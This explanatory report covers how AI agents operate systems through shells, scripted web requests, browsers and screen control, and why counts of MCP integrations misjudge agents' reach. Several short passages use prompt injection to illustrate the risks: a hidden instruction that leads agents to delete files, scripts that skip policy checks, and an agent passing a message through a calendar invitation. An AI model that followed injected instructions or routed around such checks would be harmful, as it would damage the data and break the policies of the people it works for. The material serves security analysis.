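# What AI Agents Can Reach Without Dedicated Integrations

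## What does it mean for an agent to reach a system?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and see the results. An agent can send an email or edit a spreadsheet itself, while a chatbot only produces text for a person to use. Researchers and governments want to know how many systems agents can affect. A common way to estimate this is to count integrations, which are pieces of software built to connect agents to a particular system, such as a calendar or a payment service. This method assumes that agents reach systems mainly through integrations. However, many agents also have general-purpose tools, such as a web browser or the ability to write and run code, that let them act on systems without an integration.

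### How an agent acts on something outside itself

A user who keeps a budget spreadsheet in Google Drive might ask an agent to correct one figure in it. The software that runs the agent's loop, called the harness, sends the request to the model with a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call to read, compute on or change something outside the model. The model cannot open a file itself, so it outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The first call searches Drive for files with "budget" in the name. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then outputs a call to open the file, then another to change the cell. The loop ends when the model outputs an ordinary answer instead of another call.

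The search tool usually relies on an application programming interface, or API, which is the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs. Drive's API includes requests to list, download and change files, and ordinary apps used it long before agents did. An integration packages such requests in a form that agents can use. Many developers now do this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers agents tools, which the MCP specification defines as functions for the model to execute. A Drive server, for example, might offer one tool for searching and another for reading files, and translate each call into requests to Drive's API. One server works with any compatible agent, which is why the post on the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* study compares the protocol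 to a universal plug.

To get a file from Drive, a program must include a credential in its request. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of the right to act, such as a password, an API token, a key, or the session cookie that keeps a browser logged in. Each credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it allows. For example, a token may allow an agent to read the budget but not to delete the folder.

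What an agent can reach also depends on its environment, which is the machine it runs on and the files, network access and logged-in sessions available there. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can use. If a sandbox blocks Google's addresses, a program inside it cannot connect to Drive, even with a token that grants full access.

### The case for counting integrations

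A language model without tools can affect only its reader. An agent therefore acts on other software only through tools, so a list of the available tools should show what agents can do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) holds that tools define an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers to track this space.

The step from tools in general to integrations in particular rests on how Anthropic described the problem when it launched the Model Context Protocol. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic described even the best models as cut off from data and observed that each new data source needed its own custom implementation. If so, each integration gives agents access to one more system, and the number of integrations rises with the number of systems that agents can affect.

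Counting MCP servers is also practical because developers publish them openly, with creation dates and descriptions of each tool, whereas companies hold most records of what agents do. Published servers can also give early warning of new agent abilities, such as editing calendars. Stein found that an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024, months before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its own product in April 2025 and OpenAI did the same that August.

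Companies also use such counts, usually as a sign of success. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) cites more than 10,000 active public servers as evidence of adoption. Servers now connect to a wider range of things, too. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists servers for music production, 3D modelling and video editing, and one that passes plain-language instructions to robots, including industrial machines.

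Treating the total as a number of systems is misleading because one system can have several integrations. Anthropic supplied a Drive server in 2024, for example, and Google has since released its own. A published server also gives an agent no access until someone installs it and supplies any credential the system requires. More seriously, a system may have been reachable before its integration existed. In a survey by Zuplo (2026), 58% of people building MCP servers were wrapping existing APIs, and only 23% were creating new ones. Zuplo sells API software and drew respondents partly from its own network, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but wrapping existing APIs is plainly common. A program with a valid token could have called those APIs before the servers appeared.

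### Several ways into the same Google Drive

In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it. It can also do so through a browser tool if the user provides the Google login, or through a code execution tool if the user provides an API token.

With the dedicated tool, the user clicks a button to connect the account, Google asks for consent, and the integration receives a token. The agent then calls the search and edit functions that the integration's developer chose to include. With the browser, the agent opens the Drive website, logs in if it isn't already logged in, and uses the same pages a person would, clicking the spreadsheet and typing the new figure into the cell. With code execution, the agent writes a short program that sends Drive's API a request with the token attached. The spreadsheet has the same corrected figure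 in all three cases.

A count of integrations includes only the dedicated tool under Google Drive. It may also include the browser tool, but without showing that the tool can reach Drive. Anthropic's first batch of ready-made servers included one for Google Drive and one for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. Each counts as one integration, although the Drive server connects to a single service and the Puppeteer server to any website that will load. Code execution may not be counted at all, since many agent products have it built in and need no published server for it.

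All three routes require access to the user's account before an agent can reach the private files in it, whether the user grants that access on a consent screen, types in a password or leaves a token in a settings file. An agent with a browser and no login gets only as far as Google's sign-in page. This is evidence against a careless version of the objection, which claims that general-purpose tools open everything to everyone. It also suggests that having a credential is a better predictor of whether an agent can get into Drive than the existence of a Drive integration.

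Stein describes the count as a lower bound on the actions available to agents, because developers also build private integrations and distribute tools through other channels. Even a complete register of integrations, including private ones, would leave out the agent in the Drive example, which edits the budget through a browser.

From 1 February 2027, Google will require agents to connect to Drive, Gmail and its other Workspace services through its own MCP servers or its command-line program, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Conventional applications may continue to use the ordinary APIs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google as saying that it built those APIs "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". OAuth is a standard that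 lets a user grant a program access through a token instead of a password. In other words, Google no longer considers it safe to assume that a person wanted an action just because the agent taking it holds a valid token.

If every system owner did this and could enforce it, counts of integrations would much more accurately reflect what agents can reach. At present, Google's rule appears to limit direct API access without blocking it. Gerke reports in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that agents that keep calling the APIs directly will be held to the free tier's usage limits, whatever plan the customer has bought. Those limits matter for an agent that processes thousands of files but hardly affect one that corrects a single spreadsheet. Google also needs to know which programs are agents. It requires external agents to identify themselves with a dedicated type of OAuth client, but it is unclear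 whether this would identify a program that an agent writes and runs with a token Google issued to an ordinary application.

The new servers also show that an integration can give an agent less access to a system than the account it connects to. In *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, Smith (2026) found from the Gmail server's tool list that it can search mail, read threads, write drafts and apply labels, but cannot send messages because Google keeps the sending tools for approved partners. A count of systems open to agents would include Gmail, even though an agent restricted to that server could not email anyone. An agent controlling a logged-in browser could send the email by clicking the Send button.

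### Reach, reliability and use

An agent's reach is the set of systems it could read or change, given its tools, environment and credentials. Reach depends on the setup, so the same model may be limited to a scratch folder at one company and able to alter the payroll at another. A system can be within an agent's reach even if the agent never tries to use it or would fail at a given task there.

Whether the agent would succeed is a matter of reliability. An agent that has the user's Drive open in a browser can reach the budget, but it may still open last year's copy by mistake or type the figure into the wrong row. Such errors can happen even when the tools work well. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the case of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only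 the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. The agent could reach the whole mailbox but misread the instruction.

Measuring use, meaning what agents do in practice, requires different evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. This measures use, but only in relative terms. Calls could grow that much without any new system becoming available, if people used their existing connections more. Download figures are harder to interpret. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put downloads of the protocol's software development kits at more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, which suggests a lot of building and installing. But as Stein points out about downloads of individual servers, an installation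 is different from a tool call, and some servers run remotely and need no download.

These quantities can differ. Agents may use a handful of systems heavily while a login they have never used gives them reach into fifty more. They may also be able to reach a system but operate it so badly that nobody lets them try. An argument that goes from the number of integrations to a claim about what agents are doing needs evidence of how integrations relate to reach, and separate evidence of how reach relates to use.

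### Why anyone wants to know

Reach matters mainly because it limits the direct harm an agent can do when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. The agent may make an error, or the person who runs it may misuse it. An attacker may also hijack it, most often by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model then follows. Stein adds misalignment, where the model itself tends towards actions that its users did not intend. These causes are very different and have different remedies.

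Two agents running on the same model might each read a document with a hidden instruction to delete every file they can find. One works in a sandbox that contains a copy of the budget, and the other holds an access token for the company's entire Drive. If both follow the instruction, the first deletes a copy and the second deletes the company's archive. Anthropic makes the general argument by dividing an agent into the model, the tools, the harness and the environment. It observes that most security testing concentrates on the model, while the harness and the environment determine how much damage follows when the model fails. It recommends that organisations ask how much damage a compromised agent could do, and match their safeguards to what the agent can reach. The reasoning does not depend on Anthropic's interest, as a seller of agents, in rules that vary with the setting, and security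 engineers have long applied the same principle to human staff and ordinary software.

Governments are concerned with the combined reach of many agents. Large numbers of agents run on a few models, so a fault in one widely used model could appear in every agent that runs on it at the same time, and the possible damage would depend on what those agents can reach together. This is partly why the UK AI Security Institute studied agent tools with the Bank of England, which is concerned with how far agents can get into payment systems and markets.

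An agent's reach limits the direct harm it can do, but is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. The limit is also imperfect. An agent that can only talk may still mislead its user into doing the damage, and in another of Anthropic's cases, an agent without email access can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. For a firm that relies on this limit, underestimating reach is usually worse than overestimating it, which wastes money on unnecessary safeguards. A firm that finds no Drive connector in its list of integrations may conclude that its files are safe and leave them without safeguards, even though its staff run agents on laptops with Drive open in the browser.

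## How does an agent use a system that has no integration?

Google Drive has several integrations, so an agent can edit a budget there without using the browser. Many systems have no integration. A small boat-hire company, for example, may keep its bookings in software that a local programmer wrote ten years ago, and nobody is likely to publish an MCP server for it. A customer phones to move booking 4417 from Tuesday to Thursday, and the owner asks an agent on the office computer to make the change.

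The agent has to use whatever interface the software already offers to people or other programs. This could be a command-line program that staff use, the server behind the company's website, a web page for staff, or a desktop application on an office computer. Few small systems have all of these, but the agent needs only one. The steps differ a good deal depending on which one it uses.

### Running a command-line program

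A person uses a command-line program by typing its name and some instructions into a terminal, and the program prints text in reply. A shell, such as bash, reads these typed lines and runs the programs they name. To give an agent a shell, a developer adds a single tool that takes a command as text. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the model receives whatever the command printed, including error messages. The bash session stays open between commands, so a file that one command creates is still there for the next.

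For the booking, the agent starts with the owner's request, a description of the shell tool and perhaps a line of instructions naming the program, `bookings`. The model's training didn't cover this program. The agent runs `bookings --help`, which lists the subcommands `find`, `show`, `move` and `cancel`. It then runs `bookings move --help` and learns that `move` requires a booking number and a date written as day, month and year. After running `bookings show 4417` to check the customer's name, it runs `bookings move 4417 --to 15-10-2026`. The program prints the booking with its new date, and the agent tells the owner that the change is made.

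The help text serves the same purpose as tool descriptions in an integration. *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, a post by a developer who builds agents, reports that agents are surprisingly good at working through a program's tree of subcommands this way. In a passage quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog, Peter Steinberger, who runs several coding agents at once, describes letting the agent guess a command without asking for help first. The command fails, the program prints its help menu, and the model then has the instructions it needs. Willison adds that help text works particularly well when it includes examples. For popular programs such as GitHub's `gh`, models have usually seen enough in training to start without help.

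The boat company's program has no such advantage. Ronacher (2025), in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, reports that agents routinely fail when they first use a command-line program, because programs vary between computers and versions and some have no documentation. Unfamiliar syntax makes this worse. Models also sometimes have trouble passing line breaks and unusual characters through a shell, so adding a two-line note to the booking could be harder than changing its date.

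The owner supplies the credential by signing in to the program once, and the program saves a token in a file. Whenever anyone runs the program, it reads the token from that file, so the model never has to receive it. *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* describes personal agents that use GitHub, Google Cloud and Cloudflare through such sign-ins. However, an agent with a shell can usually open any file the user can, including the one that holds the token. Anthropic's *Bash tool* also gives the model access to environment variables, the named settings in which developers often store keys.

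### Why one shell tool goes so far

None of these commands required a tool made for bookings. The same shell tool can run any program on the computer that the user's account may run, and it can combine several in one command. Suppose a storm closes the harbour on Tuesday and the owner wants to move all forty of that day's hires. The model can write one command that lists Tuesday's bookings, picks out their numbers, runs `move` on each and saves any failures to a file. It then only needs to read the failures. With an integration whose tool moves one booking per call, the model would have to write forty calls and read forty results.

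Programmers call this property composition, and it extends to programs that nobody designed to work together. Ronacher had an agent operate LLDB, a debugger built for a person at the keyboard. The agent ran it inside tmux, which keeps terminal sessions open in the background, and used separate commands to send keystrokes, wait and capture the text on the screen. When complex characters caused errors, it sometimes encoded them differently and had another program decode them. But in some tests, the agent renamed the session halfway through and then forgot that it had a session.

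An agent can also use a shell to install programs that the computer lacks. Anthropic's *Bash tool* gives an example in which three commands install a Python library for sending web requests, write a short script that fetches a joke from a public web service, and run the script. Even if the computer lacked the library at the start, the agent needed no tool besides the shell.

A list of tools shows little of what an agent with a shell can do, because that depends on what is on the computer and what the agent can download. To install anything, the agent needs a network connection to a package source and permission to write to the disk, and a sandbox can block both.

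### Writing code that sends web requests

If the boat company has no command-line program, the agent can write a small one. When a customer changes a booking on the company's website, the browser sends the server a request, which is a short message with an address, a method such as GET (to read) or PATCH (to change), and the new data. The agent's program can send the same request, and the server will treat it the same way unless the company checks for signs of automation.

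The model outputs a few lines of Python that send the request with Thursday's date, along with the command to run them. It receives the server's reply, which might be the updated booking or an error message about the date format. If it gets the error, it corrects the script and runs it again.

To write the request, the model needs the right address and field names. The agent can read these in the programmer's documentation, if there is any. Otherwise, the source code may still be on the office computer, or the agent can learn from error messages. It can also watch the requests the website sends. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* includes a function, off by default, that lists the requests a page has sent, with the address and outcome of each. An agent could move a test booking on the web page and see which address the page used. People have long worked out undocumented interfaces in similar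 ways, and independent developers often build unofficial MCP servers by reverse-engineering a service's API or imitating a user in a browser, according to a 2025 analysis from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

The credential may be a token that the owner has put in a settings file, or a cookie from a browser where someone has already logged in. Zechner (2025), in *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, wanted a script to collect pages from a site while appearing to be him. Browsers hide some login cookies from code that runs inside a page, so he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a small tool that could read them from outside the page. Giving the instruction took him less than a minute. A script with the boat company's staff cookie could likewise change bookings until the session ended.

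In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested this route on a much larger business system. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, an open-core program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. Their agent's only tool was bash. The researchers gave it database credentials, a folder for temporary files and basic examples of five of Odoo's record types, but no full documentation, so it had to write scripts to explore the system before it could write scripts to do the work. Running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent created sales orders, chose suppliers and issued invoices, but it became unreliable as the tasks grew more complex. The researchers say such work would typically require dedicated integrations.

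The experiment shows that an agent can operate a complicated business system without a tool made for it. But the researchers had already given the agent a login and access to the system. Odoo's code is also public and the program has millions of users, so it probably appeared in the models' training data. An agent would have less information to work from with private software written by a local programmer.

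An agent that uses general-purpose tools instead of a dedicated integration may also bypass the integration's checks. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a banking agent whose money-transfer tool contains rules that block prohibited transactions. A script that bypasses such a tool is subject only to the server's own checks. In their tests, Odoo rejected badly formed entries but accepted orders that broke the company's purchasing policy. Similarly, if the boat company's rule against hiring out a boat under repair exists only in the staff web page, a script that writes directly to the server can break it.

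### Reading and clicking a web page

Staff at the boat company normally change bookings on a web page, and an agent with a browser can use the same page. The model receives text and images, so software has to turn the page into text or an image.

A page arrives from the server largely as HTML, a text format that describes its contents and layout. The HTML is complete but long, and most of it has nothing to do with the booking. The model can write a line of JavaScript that runs inside the page and returns only the part it needs. Zechner's agent works this way, using four small scripts that start the browser, open an address, run JavaScript in the page and take a screenshot.

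Another solution uses the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers produce for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. The tree lists headings, links, fields and buttons with their labels and leaves out decoration. Anthropic's browser tool returns it as text, with a reference for each element. For the booking page, the model might receive `textbox "Hire date" [ref_7]` and `button "Save changes" [ref_9]`. It then outputs one call that sets `ref_7` to Thursday's date and another that clicks `ref_9`. The software controlling the browser records which element each reference stands for, so the click reaches the button even if the layout has shifted. When the page changes substantially, the references stop working and the model has to read the page again. The MCP server for Playwright, a widely used program for automating browsers, works the same way.

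The change takes perhaps eight actions: open the page, read it, type 4417 in the search box, press Enter, read the result, set the date, click the button and read the page again to confirm. The model can output several of these together. Anthropic tells developers to run such a batch in order and stop at the first failure, because each action usually depends on the one before. Otherwise, if the click on the search box failed, the agent might type the booking number into another field.

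If the calendar of boats is a drawing rather than a set of labelled elements, the tree may contain nothing for Thursday. It may also lack the contents of embedded video and remote-desktop windows. In these cases the model works from a screenshot and clicks by position. Anthropic recommends reading the tree first because, on a typical page, it often uses fewer tokens than an image and gives the model references it can act on immediately.

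In all these cases, the model learns the interface from labels written for human staff. It also uses the same credential as staff, a browser session in which a person has already logged in. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* describes an agent that opens tabs in the user's own browser and shares its logins, so it can work in Gmail, Notion or any other web application the user is signed in to "without API connectors". One suggested use is copying each row of a contacts file into a customer database through the database's web form, much like the boat company's case. If the agent meets a login page or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, it pauses and asks the user to handle it. Zechner instead copies his Chrome profile, including its cookies and logins, into a second browser that the agent controls.

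Developers seem to want this route mainly when the others are unavailable. In O'Reilly's analysis of 2,874 MCP servers, two of the ten with the most GitHub stars, which users add as bookmarks, are for browser control. O'Reilly attributes their popularity to the many services that lack a usable API or tightly restrict the one they have. Stars are weak evidence of use, but the explanation fits the boat company well enough.

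### Controlling the screen

Some software, such as a booking system that runs only as a program on an office computer, has no web page. An agent can still operate it through computer use, working from screenshots.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the model 17 functions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a position, dragging, typing and pressing a key. For the booking, the model first requests a screenshot and receives an image of the desktop. It outputs a double click on the booking program's icon, then requests another screenshot. Once the window is open, it clicks the search box, types 4417 and presses Return. If the text is too small to read, it requests an enlarged view of that part of the screen. It then clicks the date, types the new one, clicks the save button and takes a last screenshot to check whether the change was saved. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes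 an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to check after each step.

To click, the model outputs a tool call with two numbers, such as 640 and 412, which give a position in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. Software outside the model then moves the mouse pointer there and presses the button. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could produce these coordinates. Willison noted at the time that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't.

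The screenshot is often smaller than the real screen, because models accept images only up to a certain size. The software then has to convert the numbers:

real position = position in the screenshot × (width of the real screen ÷ width of the screenshot)

The software converts the vertical position the same way, using the heights. Suppose the office screen is 2,560 pixels wide and 1,600 high, and the software shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 by 800. A click at 640 across and 412 down becomes a click at 1,280 across and 824 down. If the software omits the conversion, the click lands too far up and to the left, and the model may be unable to identify why nothing happened. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls shrinking the images before sending them the most effective improvement a developer can make.

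If someone has left the booking program open and logged in, the agent needs no further credential. If not, Anthropic suggests putting the username and password in the model's instructions, but warns that this raises the risk from prompt injection. The model then has the password as text, whereas a command-line program can read a saved token without showing it to the model.

### What has to be in place

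Each route requires something of the booking system and something of the computer on which the agent runs.

| Route | What the booking system must have | What the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line program | A program that runs from typed commands | A shell tool, a copy of the program and a saved sign-in |
| Web requests | A server that accepts requests from programs | A tool that runs code, a network connection to the server, and a token or cookie |
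| Browser | A website | A browser, software that drives it and a logged-in session |
| Screen control | A window that a person can operate | A desktop with the program on it, software that captures the screen and moves the mouse, and a login |

The further down the table a method is, the less the system's owner has to provide. A command-line program exists only if someone wrote it, whereas screen control works with nearly anything that staff can already use. None of the methods requires the owner to have considered AI agents. As with Drive, they all still require a login if the system does.

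Programs operated other companies' software in this way long before language models. From around the end of the 1990s, firms such as Yodlee, which gathered a customer's accounts in one place, asked people for their online-banking passwords. Their software then logged in as the customer and copied balances from the bank's web pages. This practice, called screen scraping, needed no help from banks, and they often objected to it. Offices use robotic process automation, sold by companies such as UiPath and Blue Prism, in a similar way. The software repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes, often to move data between old systems that have no API.

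Those programs followed scripts that people had prepared for particular screens, and a redesigned page could break them. An agent can try to use a screen that nobody prepared it for, so it needs no advance work for each new system. Otherwise the older cases closely resemble agent use. A count of official banking interfaces, for example, would have missed every bank that aggregators reached with a customer's password. O'Reilly's analysis suggests that regulators could steer automation towards documented interfaces, as open-banking guidance has done in the United States.

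### The argument over command lines and MCP

Developers who gave their agents a shell soon asked why they needed MCP servers. Zechner (2025) observes in *MCP vs CLI* that many servers, such as GitHub's, only repackage what a command-line program already does.

Much of the complaint concerns context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The harness usually gives the model a description of every tool on every connected server, whether or not the task calls for it. Zechner measured 13,700 tokens for the 21 tools of Playwright's server and 18,000 for the 26 tools of a similar one for Chrome, about 7% and 9% of Claude's context. The instructions for his own browser scripts take 225 tokens, and his agent reads them only when it needs a browser. His scripts also do less, as he acknowledges,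 because a public server has to serve everyone and he wanted only a handful of functions. Servers can also shrink. Willison passed on a count of 55,000 tokens for GitHub's server in August 2025, and by October Steinberger put it at 23,000.

Ronacher (2025), in *Tools*, objects more to MCP's lack of composition. When an MCP tool returns a result, the model has to reproduce whatever part of it the next tool needs, whereas code can pass it directly from one program to the next. Ronacher wanted to convert his whole blog from one text format to another, but he feared that a model rewriting the posts would subtly alter the wording. Instead, he had the model write one script to convert the posts, a second to compare the old and new pages, and a third to summarise the differences for another round. After about 30 minutes the result was acceptable, and he could trust it because he had reviewed the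 method. A script also makes work faster to repeat. In his later post, an agent took about 45 seconds and seven tool calls to debug a small program, but under five seconds and one call to repeat the work from a saved script.

He concedes that browsers are harder. On an unfamiliar page, a script can't replace the model, because the model has to look at the page before choosing each click. Once the agent knows a page's structure, it can write the clicks into a script and run it hundreds of times.

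Anyone can check the token counts, but the rest of the case comes from expert programmers describing their own work on computers they control, where a mistake wastes an afternoon. Even Zechner reports that in an earlier, light test, both approaches could be efficient if the developer took care.

Defenders of integrations point to how dedicated tools handle inputs. *mcps are not like other apis* (2025) restates the ordinary rules of API design: each function should do one thing, and it should declare and check its inputs so that a bad call fails as early as possible. A tool for moving bookings, for example, can require a booking number and a valid date. A shell tool accepts any text, so whether a mistyped date causes an error depends on the program that receives it.

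A stronger reply concerns logins. An agent could read a service's documentation and write its own code to log in, but Kenton Varda, in a comment quoted by Willison, argues that nobody should want this because the agent would then hold the token. With MCP, the harness can log in and keep the token from the model. Under OAuth, developers traditionally registered a program in advance with each service it used, but an agent's developer can't know which servers users will connect. MCP therefore adopted a way for programs to register themselves on first contact, which Varda says hardly anyone had implemented before. In June 2026, another commenter, Sean Lynch, suggested that an ideal MCP might handle only logins.

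Companies also want to know what their agents have done. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent design (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), identifies two controls that MCP makes possible at the point of connection: lists of approved tools and audit logs. A log of MCP calls can show that an agent called a tool to move booking 4417 to a certain date. A log of shell commands may show only that the agent ran `fix.py`, and someone then has to find the file and work out what it did. *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* adds that in large companies one team often runs the official servers while other teams build agents that use them. A company that deployed command-line programs with saved logins alongside each agent would lose this separation.

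The two camps have since moved closer together. In November 2025, Anthropic proposed presenting MCP tools to the agent as functions in code files. In its example, a script copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database without passing the text through the model. Ronacher, from the other camp, built an MCP server with a single tool, which runs any Python code the model sends. His example can start other programs and type into them, so this one tool gives the agent much of what a shell does. Like the Puppeteer server, it counts as a single integration.

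Both camps agree that an agent with a full terminal and open internet access can call APIs directly, which is the main point for estimating reach. Willison defended MCP in September 2026, after a new version of the protocol revived his interest in it, and listed benefits including login handling, audit logs and control over which services an agent can use. In the same comment, he grants that an agent with that much access has almost no reason to use MCP. He argues that integrations make access easier to manage, and doesn't claim that agents would lack access without them.

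Willison had seen this himself that June, when he wanted to change a rule on Cloudflare, the service that protects his website. He tried Cloudflare's own MCP server with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the server couldn't edit that kind of rule. He then had the agent use Cloudflare's ordinary API, and it made the change. This is one anecdote about an expert with full rights to his own account, but it shows that an agent with a shell may depend very little on what an integration offers.

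### Written instructions in place of an integration

The agent at the boat company had to work out how to use the `bookings` program from its help text, and without notes it would have to do so again in every new session. The owner could instead write the steps down once, in a set of instructions that developers call a skill.

In Anthropic's format, a skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description. Anthropic explains that the harness puts only the names and descriptions of the installed skills into the model's instructions at the start. The agent opens the full text when a task calls for it, so even a long skill takes up almost no space in the model's context until then. The folder may also hold other files. A sample in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* has a guide to a company's documents, a guide to its slides and a short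 program that applies the company's template.

A skill for the boat company might include instructions to run `bookings show` before `bookings move`, to write the day before the month, and never to move a hire onto a day when the boat is under repair. *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* separates procedures like these from background information, such as what the columns in a company's tables mean. According to the post, skills are useful mostly for things the model couldn't have learned in training. It cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills written by people greatly improved performance, while skills written by the model didn't help or made it worse.

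Developers were doing this before the format existed, and Zechner's 225 tokens of instructions are effectively a skill. The format has since spread beyond Anthropic. Willison reported that OpenAI added skills to the documentation for Codex, its coding agent, in December 2025. In October 2026, Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already looked after MCP.

A skill made only of instructions gives an agent no new access. The boat company's skill contains no login, and an agent without a shell couldn't run the commands in it. The skill does make the agent more likely to use its existing access correctly, including by following the rule about repairs, which the server may not enforce. A skill that includes a program is closer to an integration. If the owner adds a script that moves bookings, the skill does the same job as a small MCP server, but it won't appear in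 any register of MCP servers.

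## How much do counts of integrations miss?

Counts of integrations based on registers of MCP servers miss skills and the shells built into coding agents, but they can also include the same function dozens of times. Nobody has measured the overall error, because that would take a list of every system agents can reach. The most useful evidence comes from Stein, who counted tools and also estimated how much developers use them. The two measures give very different results for general-purpose tools.

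### How Stein counted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects with at least one star that mention "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README, and added about 2,400 from Smithery, a large registry of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates from the 73,338 candidates and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 discard documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026, with 177,436 tools.

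The list of tools comes from each server's README, so the study doesn't test whether the tools work. Stein also read each README at only one date. For servers that existed before October 2025, that date was 1 October 2025, so the list omits any tools their developers added later.

Claude then labelled each server narrow or general-purpose, a distinction taken from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A narrow server connects agents to something fixed in advance, such as one company's API or a particular database. A general-purpose server gives them access to an open-ended environment, such as the web or a whole desktop. For example, a server for the payment company Stripe is narrow, while Desktop Commander, which runs any terminal command and reads and writes files, is general-purpose. Each tool takes its server's label. The general-purpose class is slightly wider than shells, browsers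 and screen control because it also includes web search, which lets an agent read pages but not change them.

Stein had no records of tool calls and used downloads as a proxy for use. Developers install many MCP servers from NPM and PyPI, the standard public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, and both publish download figures. Stein found monthly figures for 3,854 of the servers, which provide 42,498 of the tools. Combined downloads of these servers grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

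### A seventh of the tools, almost half of the downloads

By number, general-purpose tools are a small minority. When Stein weights the tools by downloads, they come to nearly half.

| Measure | General-purpose share |
|---|---|
| Published tools | 14.3% |
| Published servers | About 21%, with little change over time |
| Downloads over the whole period | 45.4% |
| Monthly downloads | 41% at the start, 50% at the end |

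The general-purpose share is higher for servers than for tools because general-purpose servers have fewer tools on average. If both figures are right, general-purpose servers average about six tools each, compared with about ten for narrow servers.

The number of tools on a server depends largely on how its developer divides up the work. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of MCP servers, found 91 tools on GitHub's server and 29 on Playwright's. A count of tools therefore gives GitHub's server about three times the weight of Playwright's, although the Playwright server can open GitHub and any other website.

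A developer who relies on integrations needs another narrow server for each new service. If the agent has a browser, the developer may need only another login. Thousands of narrow servers can therefore appear while most people who want browser control install the same one or two.

The number of servers is a poor guide to change over time. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to more than 177,000. The general-purpose share of servers stayed near 21%, while the general-purpose share of downloads rose by nine percentage points. Stein's fitted curve for the download share levels off at 55%, but the 95% confidence interval for that level runs from 50% to 100%, so it gives almost no indication of where the rise will stop.

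Servers that let agents change things, not just read or analyse them, account for 94% of general-purpose downloads. Stein infers that agents are taking the actions with the greatest potential consequences in the least controlled environments, such as the open web, rather than through restricted APIs. This inference depends on how closely downloads track use.

### Problems with the download figures

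The labels are the first weak point. Six people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 servers as narrow or general-purpose, and they agreed with Claude 72% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.3, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa can be this low despite 72% agreement because most servers are narrow. Claude labelled only about a fifth general-purpose, so a person who answered "narrow" every time would have agreed with it on nearly four servers in five.

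The instructions given to Claude may also have led it to misclassify some servers. They include a worked example in which a server with almost no documentation is labeled general-purpose. Stein dropped servers whose READMEs described no clear tools, which should limit the effect, but vague descriptions could still have raised the general-purpose share.

Stein could match only a fifth of the servers to download data. Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of downloads on NPM, and another 13 account for 42.9% on PyPI. Stein acknowledges that the results are sensitive to mistakes about these servers. If Claude mislabelled one of them, the general-purpose share could be several percentage points too high or too low.

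The 45.4% figure also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing Playwright's server counts as 29 uses, even if the agent only ever opens a single page, while installing a server with four tools counts as four. The weighting therefore partly reflects how developers package their tools, a problem it shares with the simple count.

Downloads also record some kinds of use much better than others. A developer who adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine raises the count, and may raise it again on the next new machine, but an office worker who switches on a ready-made connector in a chat application does not. Atlassian, which sells workplace software such as the project tracker Jira, runs an MCP server on its own computers, so customers have no package to install. The company claims that the server has more than a million monthly users, 44% of them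 outside software teams, and handles over five million tool calls every working day, nearly a third of which create or change something. These figures come from the company's own promotional post, but even a fraction of that activity would be substantial use of a dedicated integration that package downloads leave out.

Stein made one check on this, using Smithery's published counts of how often people use servers through its platform, including remotely hosted ones. Tools for software and IT made up about 80% of that use, compared with 90% of downloads from NPM and PyPI. So the downloads do lean towards developers, who may also be more likely than others to install browser and terminal tools.

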